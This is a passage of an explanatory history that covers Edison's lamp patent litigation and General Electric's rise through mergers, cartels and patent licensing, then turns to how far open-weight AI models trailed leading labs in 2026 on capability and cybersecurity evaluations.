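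The courts treated design-arounds as plausible substitutes. In 1893 Edison's companies sought an injunction against the Mount Morris Electric Light Company, a New York firm that used infringing lamps. Judge Lacombe granted it, partly because the firm had not shown that it couldn't buy non-infringing lamps.

### Did the patent slow progress?

In two influential papers, published in 1990 and 1994, the legal scholar Robert Merges and the economist Richard Nelson argued that a broad patent on a pioneering invention can hold back everyone who might improve on it. Edison's lamp was a leading example. In their account, the courts' support for Edison's patent made competition impossible, slowed the fall in lamp prices and let General Electric neglect research. Most of their evidence on the lamp came from Bright.

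Katznelson and Howells reply that nearly all of this is wrong. They found 392 American patents on electric lamps from applications filed before 1900. The Edison companies and General Electric held 99 of them. Of the rest, 103 described lamps that did not use Edison's invention, and 190 covered features that could go into a lamp like his.

The dates of the patent applications support part of their case. After Edison's company sued over the filament in 1886, other inventors mostly patented improvements to lamps of his type, such as better seals. After the 1891 ruling they turned to lamps that avoided his claims, and they patented these about three times as fast once the appeal court had upheld the ruling. Katznelson gives the increase as three patents a year to 17 in *Thomas Edison and the Consumer Welfare Benefits of Patent Enforcement* (IPWatchdog, 2021), a summary of the published version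 of the study. Together with Westinghouse's launch two days after the appeal ruling, this is good evidence that enforcement caused the search for alternatives.

It is weaker evidence of progress, because most of the alternatives did not sell. Katznelson and Howells argue that some were valuable later, and count 607 later patents that cite or rely on 22 of the designs. But more than 500 of those cite or rely on one design, Nikola Tesla's high-frequency coil. The other 21 have fewer than a hundred citations among them. Tesla applied for his patent in April 1891, before Judge Wallace's ruling, and Katznelson and Howells acknowledge that he never said he was trying to avoid Edison's claims.

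The rest of the dispute is about the market. These are Bright's figures for the American industry, with the 1896 departures worked out from his totals:

| Year | Lamp makers in January | New makers | Closed or merged | Typical list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1891 | 32 | 10 | 8 | 50 cents |
| 1892 | 34 | 26 | 3 | 44 cents |
| 1893 | 57 | 15 | 14 | 50 cents |
| 1894 | 58 | 8 | 22 | 25 cents |
| 1895 | 44 | 2 | 11 | 18–25 cents |
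| 1896 | 35 | 6 | 8 | 12–18 cents |

Edison's patent cannot be the main reason fewer companies started making lamps. Merges and Nelson pointed to the drop in new makers from 26 in 1892 to eight in 1894, but only two entered in 1895, when the patent no longer blocked anyone. The panic of 1893 and falling prices probably discouraged more people from starting a lamp company than the patent did.

Katznelson and Howells use the total instead and conclude that the number of active makers almost doubled while General Electric was enforcing the patent. They take this count from Bright, whose price data they call extremely unreliable, but omit his warning that injunctions had temporarily closed a great many of the listed companies between 1892 and 1894. Bright thinks that probably ten or more competitors were making lamps at any one time, far fewer than 57. The large increase also came in 1892, and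 for the first nine months of that year the appeal was undecided and companies could still sell copies of Edison's lamp. The table therefore doesn't show that enforcement attracted new competitors.

Katznelson and Howells have better evidence on prices than Bright, who did not list General Electric's prices separately. They found those prices in a 1911 account by Henry Schroeder, a General Electric sales executive. The company cut its price three times in 1893, to 52.5 cents in February and to 32.5 cents by December. The 2021 summary gives a fall from about 60 cents to 20 over the whole period of enforcement. Westinghouse and Beacon charged as little as half of General Electric's price, and General Electric's cuts tended to follow theirs.

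The February cut is the most convincing of the three, because it came only a few months after the stopper lamp and before the worst of the financial panic. By December the country was in a depression, and Katznelson and Howells concede in a footnote that this may have helped lower prices. Lamps also might not have cost more without the patent. The typical price had dropped from 80 cents in 1888 to 44 cents in 1892, when anyone could copy Edison's lamp with little risk. It kept dropping after the patent expired, until General Electric and other makers agreed in August 1896 to charge about 20 cents.

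The two sides disagree most about market share. Bright writes that the Edison lamp's share of sales rose for a time from just under half to around three-quarters, but he gives no source. Katznelson and Howells calculate that General Electric had about 52 percent in 1893 and less in 1894. They add that each company's lamps fitted only its own sockets, so General Electric could not have gained a quarter of the market without replacing more than a million sockets. The objection is reasonable, although adapters existed and many makers later sold lamps with any base a customer wanted.

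Their estimate also has problems. It divides General Electric's sales, from one publication, by national sales from another, both published more than twenty years after the event. Annual figures could also hide a gain that lasted only a few months. The 1893 figure was the first to include Thomson-Houston's lamps, which raised it, but this helps their argument because it means the merger, not the patent, accounts for at least part of the 52 percent. In 2012, Katznelson and Howells described General Electric's position as stable or even weakening, but in *Exclusive Rights Stimulate Design-Around* (2021) they concluded that its market power had weakened.

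The timing of technical progress fits neither account well. Bright finds that most of the improvement in carbon filaments came before 1884 and that nothing important followed for twenty years. The slowdown therefore began before Edison's company sued anyone and continued for about ten years after the patent expired. Bright blames the lawsuits for holding back lamp design, but he also thinks engineers were busy with manufacturing and carbon seemed to have reached its limit.

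Part of the disagreement is over what counts as blocking. Katznelson and Howells hold that a patent cannot have blocked development if competitors had a close substitute or introduced advances of their own. Edison's patent blocked nothing by that standard, but the standard is very demanding. Westinghouse spent money and engineers' time on a bulb that it abandoned two years later, and several factories closed. Merges and Nelson claimed that the patent slowed progress, which it could have done without stopping anyone completely.

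The evidence best supports a position between the two. Enforcing the patent closed factories and forced Westinghouse to sell a lamp with a poorer seal, but it did not give General Electric control of prices or win back the market share Edison had lost. The prospect of a patent may have mattered more than its enforcement, because it gave inventors a reason to hurry. *Illuminating Innovation*, a law-review history of the light-bulb patents, finds that Edison's experience largely fits the legal scholar Mark Lemley's theory that patents encourage inventors to race one another.

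### Lamp making under other patent rules

Edison's patent was upheld earlier in Britain than in the United States. Edison & Swan, usually called Ediswan, won its first important case there in 1886, three years after the merger that created it. This left about seven years to enforce the patent before it expired in November 1893, compared with two in the United States. The merger also removed Swan as a rival, and he had the best argument against the patent. *Light Bulb*, Van Gompel's chapter in a history of intellectual property, describes how Swan testified for Ediswan as an expert witness and played down his own part in inventing the lamp.

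Ediswan charged 3 shillings 9 pence (about 90 cents) for a standard lamp almost until the patent expired. The same kind of lamp cost about a shilling on the Continent. Within three years after the patent expired, close to fifty new brands had entered the British market and the price had fallen to about a shilling.

Katznelson and Howells blame Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 instead of the patent. The act let local governments buy out a lighting company after 21 years on poor terms, which frightened investors away from central stations. They also note that the number of British lamp makers grew from 11 in 1889 to 14 in 1891, after Parliament amended the act in 1888. But their count ends too early. According to Bright, competition declined sharply after 1891 as Ediswan pursued its rivals, and only seven makers were left by 1893, some of them temporarily closed. The act cannot explain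 the price of lamps either, because they stayed expensive for five years after the amendment.

They are right, however, that Ediswan did not depend on Edison's patent alone. It also owned the British patent on flashing and several of Swan's patents, and a British competitor had to get around all of them at once. A London trade journal predicted in 1892 that nobody could really compete with the company until one of Swan's patents lapsed at the beginning of 1894. In the United States, Westinghouse owned the rights to flashing and to the old stopper lamps, so it had an alternative when it lost the main case.

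No company won so complete a victory on the Continent. Germany's highest court decided in 1891 that Edison's patent was valid but that Swan's lamp did not infringe it. Competition among German makers pushed prices well below a shilling, and quality suffered so badly that in 1894 the makers met to agree on standards and prices. French courts upheld some of Edison's claims but never settled the matter.

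The Netherlands had no patent law, so anyone there could make Edison's lamp. According to Van Gompel, this is why Philips started there in 1891. The company later became one of the largest lamp producers in Europe. But the lack of a Dutch patent law protected Philips only at home, and European lamp makers relied heavily on exports. Philips could sell abroad because the main patents were weak in France and Germany, and the British market opened to foreign lamps two years after Philips was founded.

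The freedom to copy probably helped Philips, but a country could have plenty of competition without abolishing patents. France had at least 18 lamp makers by 1891, and they sold standard lamps for about 25 cents, half the typical American price.

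## How General Electric came to dominate

General Electric was in a weak position when Edison's lamp patent expired in November 1894. Dozens of companies made similar lamps, and General Electric had almost gone bankrupt in the financial panic of 1893. Yet by 1912 it made about 80 percent of American lamps. A long technical lead cannot explain that rise, because most of the new filaments of those years came from Germany and Austria.

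### Complementary assets and Chandler's first movers

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why the profits from an invention so often go to someone other than the inventor. He argued that who profits depends partly on how easy the invention is to copy and partly on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to profit from it, such as factories, finance, sales staff and customers. An inventor has time to build or rent these assets if the invention is hard to copy, but otherwise the profits tend to go to whoever already has them. One of Teece's examples is the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s and soon lost the market to competitors, including General Electric.

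In *Scale and Scope* (1990), the business historian Alfred Chandler used "first mover" in an unusual sense, to mean the first company to invest in large-scale production, a distribution network and the managers to run both, even if another company invented the product. By this definition, Thomson-Houston has a better claim than Brush to be the first mover in arc lighting, although Brush was a pioneer of the technology.

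Both ideas are easy to apply to any winner in hindsight. A fairer test is what happened to General Electric's market share when its patents were weak and its other assets were strong.

### The 1892 merger

Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston were a good match because Thomson-Houston sold the arc lights and alternating-current equipment that the Edison company lacked. According to Fleck, the Edison company had the capital that Thomson-Houston needed to expand. The Edison company's owners wanted Thomson-Houston's managers, who had made a profit of $2.7 million in 1891, about $600,000 more than Edison General Electric had made on slightly higher sales. Each company also held patents that kept the other from making the best equipment it could. Edison objected that he could invent only under the pressure of competition, but he owned too few shares to stop the merger.

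The panic of 1893 soon put the new company in danger. Its predecessors had taken local lighting companies' stocks and bonds as payment, and these lost much of their value. Bright reports that General Electric's accounts went from a surplus of $1 million in January 1893 to a deficit of $14.8 million two years later. Its share price fell from 115 to below 30. J. P. Morgan's bank and other New York and Boston bankers provided the money that kept the company going.

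Westinghouse's history shows why that support mattered. George Westinghouse had avoided bringing financiers into his companies to keep control of them. When another panic came in 1907, his electrical company went into receivership and he lost control of it.

### Agreements with competitors

By 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse together had more than 75 percent of the American market for electrical equipment other than telegraphs and telephones. They had also filed hundreds of patent suits against each other. That March they agreed to share their patents for fifteen years, except those on lamps. They valued General Electric's contribution at 62.5 percent of the total and Westinghouse's at 37.5 percent. Each company had to pay the other royalties only if its share of the business exceeded that percentage.

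This arrangement was a patent pool, in which companies combine their patents and license them to one another. It let both companies sell complete modern systems, which few others could do legally. They also began to sue smaller firms. Fleck notes that a firm sued by one of the two often came under the other's control.

Lamp makers reached their separate price agreement in August 1896, when some companies were selling below cost. General Electric and six smaller companies formed an association that set prices, divided up customers and fined members who broke the rules. One of the six was Columbia, the St. Louis company that had kept making lamps with the help of Goebel's story. Ten more companies had joined by January 1901, and Westinghouse agreed to charge the same prices. General Electric then had about half of the market, and Westinghouse had 10 to 12 percent.

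The small companies could make lamps as cheaply as General Electric, because skilled workers did most of the work by hand and a large factory had no great advantage. But they could not each afford the research, engineering and marketing needed to keep up (Rogers, 1982, *The Impact and Relevance of the 1911 General Electric Lamp Case*). In 1901 two of their leaders, Franklin Terry and B. G. Tremaine, proposed combining them in a holding company, the National Electric Lamp Company. General Electric provided $120,000 in cash and received $360,000 of the new company's $500,000 in common stock.

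General Electric therefore controlled the company that its competitors had formed to keep up with it. Coffin wanted to keep the connection as quiet as possible. National's own officers ran the business and presented it to the public as a competitor, but the two companies set prices together. In 1904 General Electric began patent suits against companies that National owned. Bright finds the suits hard to understand unless General Electric wanted to look independent. Between 1904 and 1910, General Electric received about three-quarters of the more than $600,000 that National paid in dividends, several times what it had invested.

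General Electric also made agreements with suppliers. In 1895 it promised to buy all its glass from three companies, which agreed not to charge any other lamp maker less. Two makers of lamp machinery, York and Dwyer, sold equipment covered by General Electric's patents only to companies General Electric approved. General Electric had also invested in local power companies. These investments nearly ruined it in 1893 but later gave it influence over some of its largest customers.

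### The tungsten lamp

None of these agreements improved the lamp, and General Electric spent only $29,000 on improving incandescent lamps from 1894 to 1896. A hot filament gives off most of its energy as invisible heat, but the visible share grows as the temperature rises. Carbon evaporates too quickly much above 1,600°C, so a carbon lamp that lasted a reasonable time gave at most about 3.4 lumens of light per watt. A more efficient lamp needed a filament material that could run hotter.

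In 1898 the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach developed an osmium filament that was about 60 percent more efficient than General Electric's carbon filament. Westinghouse then bought the American rights to a German lamp that used metal oxides. General Electric responded in 1900 by opening a research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, under Willis Whitney, a chemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Whitney started with one assistant, and by 1904 he had raised the carbon filament's efficiency to about 4 lumens per watt by baking it at about 3,500°C.

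By the end of that year, two chemistry assistants in Vienna, Alexander Just and Franz Hanaman, had made a filament of tungsten, which melts at about 3,380°C. The filament gave 7.85 lumens per watt, nearly twice as much as Whitney's. At least three other groups in Germany and Austria were also working on tungsten, and nobody knew who would get the American patent. So General Electric bought the American rights from all the serious European contenders for a total of $760,000. It paid Just and Hanaman $250,000 of this in 1909.

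The American inventor John Heany had also claimed the tungsten filament. In 1908 it came out that his attorney and a Patent Office examiner had altered official records to make his work look earlier. A court convicted both men of conspiracy and forgery, and the Patent Office rejected Heany's applications in 1911. It granted Just and Hanaman their patent in February 1912.

The early tungsten filaments broke easily because nobody could draw the metal into wire. William Coolidge of General Electric's laboratory solved this between 1906 and 1910. Engineers usually shape a metal above its annealing temperature, the point at which heat softens it by forming new crystals. But tungsten became brittle when worked above that temperature and more flexible when worked below it. Coolidge's team repeatedly heated and hammered the tungsten just below its annealing temperature, lowered the heat as the metal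 became more flexible, and then pulled it through heated dies. Lamps with the new wire went on sale in 1911.

Irving Langmuir, who joined the laboratory in 1909, found that tungsten lamps turned black inside because atoms evaporated from the filament and settled on the glass, which even a perfect vacuum would not prevent. Nitrogen at close to atmospheric pressure knocked some of the atoms back, but it also carried heat away from the filament. Langmuir discovered that a layer of still gas of nearly constant thickness surrounds a hot wire, so a thick wire loses relatively less heat than a thin one. A tightly coiled thin wire loses heat like a thick one. With a coil and a gas filling, the filament could run about 400°C hotter.

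| Invention | How General Electric got it | Cost | Patent term | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten filament | Bought from Just and Hanaman | $250,000 | 1912–1929 | 7.85 |
| Ductile tungsten wire | Coolidge's research | About $117,000 | 1913–1930 | About 10 |
| Gas-filled lamp | Langmuir's research | About $195,000 | 1916–1933 | 12.5 at 100 watts, about 20 in the largest lamps |

General Electric spent more than twice as much on the European claims as on its own two inventions combined. It needed the purchased patent as well as its own, because a court later ruled that lamps with drawn wire also infringed Just and Hanaman's patent.

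### How the 1911 decree enlarged General Electric

In 1910 General Electric had 42 percent of the American lamp market, National had 38 percent and Westinghouse had 13 percent. In March 1911 the Justice Department sued General Electric and 34 other companies under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It objected to General Electric's hidden ownership of National, the price agreements and the supplier contracts. It also objected to a rule that dealers who wanted the new metal-filament lamps had to buy all their carbon lamps from the same group of companies.

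General Electric first planned to fight the case, but in October it accepted a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The decree banned most of these practices. It also required General Electric to dissolve National and run its factories under General Electric's own name. This ended the secrecy about who owned the factories but let General Electric keep them, which gave it 80 percent of the market.

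Rogers measures the effect with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. The index rose from 3,390 to 6,590, almost entirely because shares of 42% and 38% were combined into one of 80%, and 80² is much larger than 42² + 38². But this rise overstates the immediate change, since General Electric already owned three-quarters of National and the two charged the same prices.

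The larger harm may have been the loss of a competitor. Rogers argues that the court could have made General Electric sell its stake, and that National could have survived alone. National had its own laboratory, owned the country's main supplier of lamp bases, and held a 40 percent interest in some of the tungsten rights. Its managers were good enough that General Electric later put them in charge of its whole lamp business. Even so, an independent National would have needed licenses for Coolidge's and Langmuir's inventions, and General Electric could have set the terms. Rogers found no surviving Justice Department files that explain why the department settled for a merger.

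The decree still allowed General Electric to buy patents and to set prices in its patent licenses. The company could no longer tell shops what to charge for lamps they had bought, so in 1912 it stopped selling lamps to them. The shops became its agents, and General Electric owned each lamp until a customer paid for it.

### Quota licenses

General Electric used the tungsten patents to control how fast its competitors could grow. Its 1912 license let Westinghouse sell up to 15 percent of the two companies' combined sales of patented lamps, at a royalty of 2 percent. Westinghouse had to charge General Electric's prices and pay 10 percent on anything above its quota. If G is General Electric's sales and W is Westinghouse's quota, then

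W = 0.15(G + W), so W ≈ 0.176G

Westinghouse could therefore grow only as fast as General Electric unless it paid the higher royalty.

Many small companies began to make tungsten lamps without a license. General Electric's share of large lamps fell from 81.5 percent in 1912 to 64.2 percent in 1914. In 1916 an appeals court upheld the Just and Hanaman patent, which had almost thirteen years left. Edison's patent had only about two years left when an appeals court upheld it.

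General Electric had used its earlier victory to try to close its competitors' factories in 1892. This time, in 1916, it offered licenses to companies that had been making tungsten lamps the year before, and sued only later entrants. A small licensee paid 3 percent and received a fixed quota, often equal to a few percent of General Electric's sales or less. It could grow faster only by buying another licensee's quota. It also had to let General Electric use any lamp patents it held free of charge, so it could not keep patented improvements to itself. Of 32 small licensees, only 11 were left by 1927.

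The Supreme Court approved the Westinghouse license and the agency system in 1926. The shares below come mainly from Rogers's 1980 history of the industry. The last column adds up the shares of the companies that General Electric owned, licensed or had agreements with.

| Year | General Electric | Westinghouse | Other licensees | Independents and imports | Under General Electric's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
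| 1910 | 80%, including National | 13% | 4% | 3% | 97% |
| 1921 | 69% | 16% | 8% | 7% | 93% |
| 1923 | 61% | 16% | 9% | 14% | 86% |
| 1928 | 63% | 19% | 13% | 4% | 96% |
| 1931 | 58% | 20% | 13% | 9% | 91% |
| 1937 | 58% | 20% | 9% | 13% | 87% |
| 1941 | 57% | 19% | 10% | 14% | 86% |

According to Rogers, General Electric controlled about 90 percent of the lamp business from 1913 to the early 1940s. Lamps were very profitable. From 1935 to 1939, they brought in about a sixth of the company's sales but between a third and two-thirds of its profit.

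### How the control ended

The main patents expired between 1929 and 1933. Imports of large tungsten lamps, mostly from Japan, rose from fewer than 1 million in 1929 to almost 12 million in 1930. Some later sold for as little as 5 cents, while General Electric charged 20 cents for its standard lamps. The Japanese lamps were inefficient and burned out early, but General Electric still introduced its own 10-cent lamp in 1932. American independents grew more slowly at first, then reached about 14 percent of the market by 1941.

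The fluorescent lamp gave one licensee a reason to break away. In this lamp, current passing through mercury vapor produces ultraviolet light, which a coating inside the tube turns into visible light. Fluorescent lamps waste far less energy as heat than filament lamps do. General Electric and Westinghouse introduced the lamp in 1938 but promoted it cautiously. They had a large incandescent business to protect, and the power companies that bought their generators feared that efficient lamps would reduce demand for electricity.

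Hygrade Sylvania had much less to lose, because its license limited it to about 5.5 percent of the incandescent market. It developed its own fluorescent lamp, acquired patents to defend it and sold it aggressively. It soon had 20 percent of fluorescent sales. In 1944 a district judge sided with General Electric in their patent dispute, but by then Sylvania was a large company with other products.

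The government sued General Electric again in 1941. Most of the small companies' licenses expired at the end of 1944 without renewal, and the Westinghouse license ended in 1945. In 1949 a court ordered General Electric to license its existing lamp patents free of charge, but refused to split the company's lamp business in two. General Electric remained the largest lamp maker even after it lost control over its competitors.

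### Siemens and AEG

German courts were reluctant to uphold broad patents, so no German company could control lamp making as General Electric did. Yet Siemens & Halske and AEG led the industry there for decades. Like General Electric, both made a full range of electrical equipment, and customers who bought generators from them tended to buy their lamps too. Both also grew by merger, especially after a financial crisis began in 1901. Siemens combined its heavy electrical business with the Schuckert company in 1903, and AEG absorbed two large competitors by 1910.

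The German companies relied more on cartels, agreements among competitors to limit competition. In 1903 AEG and Siemens led eleven lamp makers from six countries in a cartel that set prices and quotas for carbon lamps. The new metal filaments weakened the cartel, which did not cover them, so in 1911 AEG, Siemens and the German Welsbach company pooled their filament patents and agreed on prices.

Competition in Germany nevertheless remained stronger than in the United States. The German Welsbach company sold a 34-candlepower tungsten lamp for 75 cents in 1906, while General Electric introduced its roughly comparable 40-watt lamp at $1.50 the next year. The German case is not fully independent of the American one, because AEG and General Electric exchanged exclusive patent licenses in 1904 and largely stayed out of each other's markets. Still, Bright finds that one company or a small group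 came to dominate lamp making in most industrial countries, and that these companies usually made a full range of electrical products. American patent law can explain how complete General Electric's control was, but not why large electrical companies led the business in other countries too.

### Technology, scale, market power or purchased inventions

In *Lighting the Path to Profit*, Reich (1992) attributes General Electric's success to a combination of its own research, purchased patents, cartels, and favorable deals with suppliers.

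General Electric rose to 80 percent mainly because its agreements and its stake in National reduced competition. It gained control of National in 1901, three years before Whitney's improved filament and ten years before Coolidge's wire went on sale, so neither invention can explain the rise. It did have some useful manufacturing patents, and Bright thinks its carbon lamps were better than those of the small companies, but these advantages did far less to reduce competition. Research became important later, when the company needed new patents to keep what it had gained.

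Economies of scale also came late. A worker in the most advanced factories made about 18 lamps an hour in 1920 and about 100 by 1942. A machine introduced in 1927 could make 50,000 glass bulbs an hour, so a few could supply most of the country. These methods favored large companies, but General Electric was already dominant when it adopted them. The evidence for later decades is mixed. Rogers concluded in 1980 that scale and customers' preference for well-known brands might explain much of the concentration in the industry, but in the 1982 paper he doubted that scale explained much of it.

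General Electric's purchase of the tungsten patent depended on its earlier success. It already had the factories, the dealers and most of the customers, so exclusive American rights were worth more to it than to a small lamp maker. Just and Hanaman could not afford to apply for an American patent when they filed in Britain and France in 1904. They made what Bright considers the most important single advance in the efficiency of incandescent lamps, but most of the American profit went to General Electric because it could sell the lamps, as one would expect from Teece's argument.

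However, complementary assets were not enough by themselves. Between 1912 and 1914, when General Electric had its largest share of the country's lamp factories but had not yet enforced the tungsten patent, its market share fell by 17 percentage points. After the main patents expired, its share fell only from 63 percent in 1928 to 57 percent in 1941. By then it had faster machines, a well-known brand and a national network of agents. It also still had its licensing system and many minor patents, so the smaller loss cannot be credited to the other assets alone.

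## How far ahead the leading AI labs are and how others catch up

Hiram Maxim had a lamp like Edison's in commercial use about five months after Edison did. Leads among AI labs are about as short. In 2026 the best open-weight models usually matched what the best closed models had done three to eight months earlier, though individual estimates run from about one month to ten. The closed labs sometimes overtook one another within weeks.

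These are lags at equal performance, so each evaluator had to decide what counts as equal. Much of the disagreement comes from that decision.

### How often first place changes hands

On Epoch AI's capability index, first place changed hands at least four times between August 2025 and March 2026.

| First place from | Model | Company | Score | Margin of error | Company's time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
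| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 146–158 | 15 weeks |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 151–161 | 3 weeks |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 150–163 | 10 weeks |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 154–165 | 2 weeks |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 155–165 | At least 12 weeks |

The margins of error overlap so much that some of these changes in the lead may not be real. Anthropic never came first in this period, but it released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two models scored within a point of each other. The scores are better evidence that three companies were roughly level than that the lead kept moving between two of them.

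A tiny difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 that November, and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 the following February. Anthropic therefore reached GPT-5's level three and a half months later if 149.9 counts as equal, and six months later if it doesn't.

By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the top since February. Epoch recalculates its scores as new results come in, so GPT-6 Astra's score here differs by a few points from those Lee reported.

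### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for that year at four months, or 8 points on the index.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last day on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag is the time since that day. To judge significance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly redrawn test results. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be higher outright.

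The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months.

GPT-5 stayed ahead of open models for longer than any of these averages. At the start of February 2026, the best open model was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 148.2 points. The closed labs had passed that score about six months earlier with the release of GPT-5, which scored 150. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 just missed 150 on April 7, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on April 20, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

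In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published lags are backward-looking. In July 2026, scaling01 put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, about five months behind on Epoch's index, but expected Moonshot to need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

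Governments have paid most attention to the lag in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

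AISI warned that this result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, an open model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. That model, GLM-5.3, still scored slightly lower on Epoch's cybersecurity index, at 160 compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview.

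Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured that lag in October. AISI counts from a model's release, and GLM-5.3 had come out by late August, so AISI's method would have given a lag about two months shorter. The newest estimate, from December, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports that an open model from October matched a closed one from June on three simulated networks. That is a lag of about four months, or five if counted to November, when Moonshot released the weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

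Open models trail in other skills too. In September, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

### Why one model can be two or eight months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The company's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the leading American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested it the same month and put the lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a third estimate, based on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

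| Evaluator | Tests | Closed model that V4 Pro matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

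CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each AI model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts them on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

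The choice of tests matters more than the formula. DeepSeek picked the tests it reported, while CAISI committed to its list in advance. Some of CAISI's results show how much depends on that choice:

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
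| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |

Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or because its questions end up in the text they collect. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from around the same time supports this explanation. Open models took eight to ten months to match closed models' scores on private tests, but only four to six on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical errors can lower the scores.

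Training on the answers can't explain everything, since V4 Pro also did badly on the public cybersecurity test. The mathematics and science tests had become too easy to separate the best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing models over several years with a single fixed set is misleading.

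Estimates of the gap also differ because indexes average across skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, according to scaling01. Kimi K3 was strong at programming but scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch's research-level mathematics test.

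Kimi K3 was further behind at building cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. A government worried about cyberattacks therefore could not regard Kimi K3 as level with the leaders, although a company choosing a cheap programming assistant reasonably could.

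CAISI's later work also gives longer lags than the Artificial Analysis index does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and comparable in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity, compared with 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

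The estimates also differ on the trend, and nobody has good evidence that the overall gap is steadily growing or shrinking. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap appears to have widened since January 2025. But AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, and yaroslavvb's estimates fell from almost ten months in late 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. CAISI's estimates of six to eight months are probably the best guide to general ability, because CAISI used some private tests and did not choose tests based on their results.

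### Models that labs hold back

All of these lags start when a lab announces or releases a model, which may be months after its staff began using it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Selected security organizations could then use it, but the public did not get a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, until June. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would have scored 161 on Epoch's index, enough to put Anthropic in first place in April.

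Public release is the better starting point for estimating when other people will have a given ability. Comparisons of what the labs themselves can do are more accurate if they use the date each lab first had the model internally, which labs rarely publish. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety tests, which could add about a month to the real gap.

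### Two labs and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

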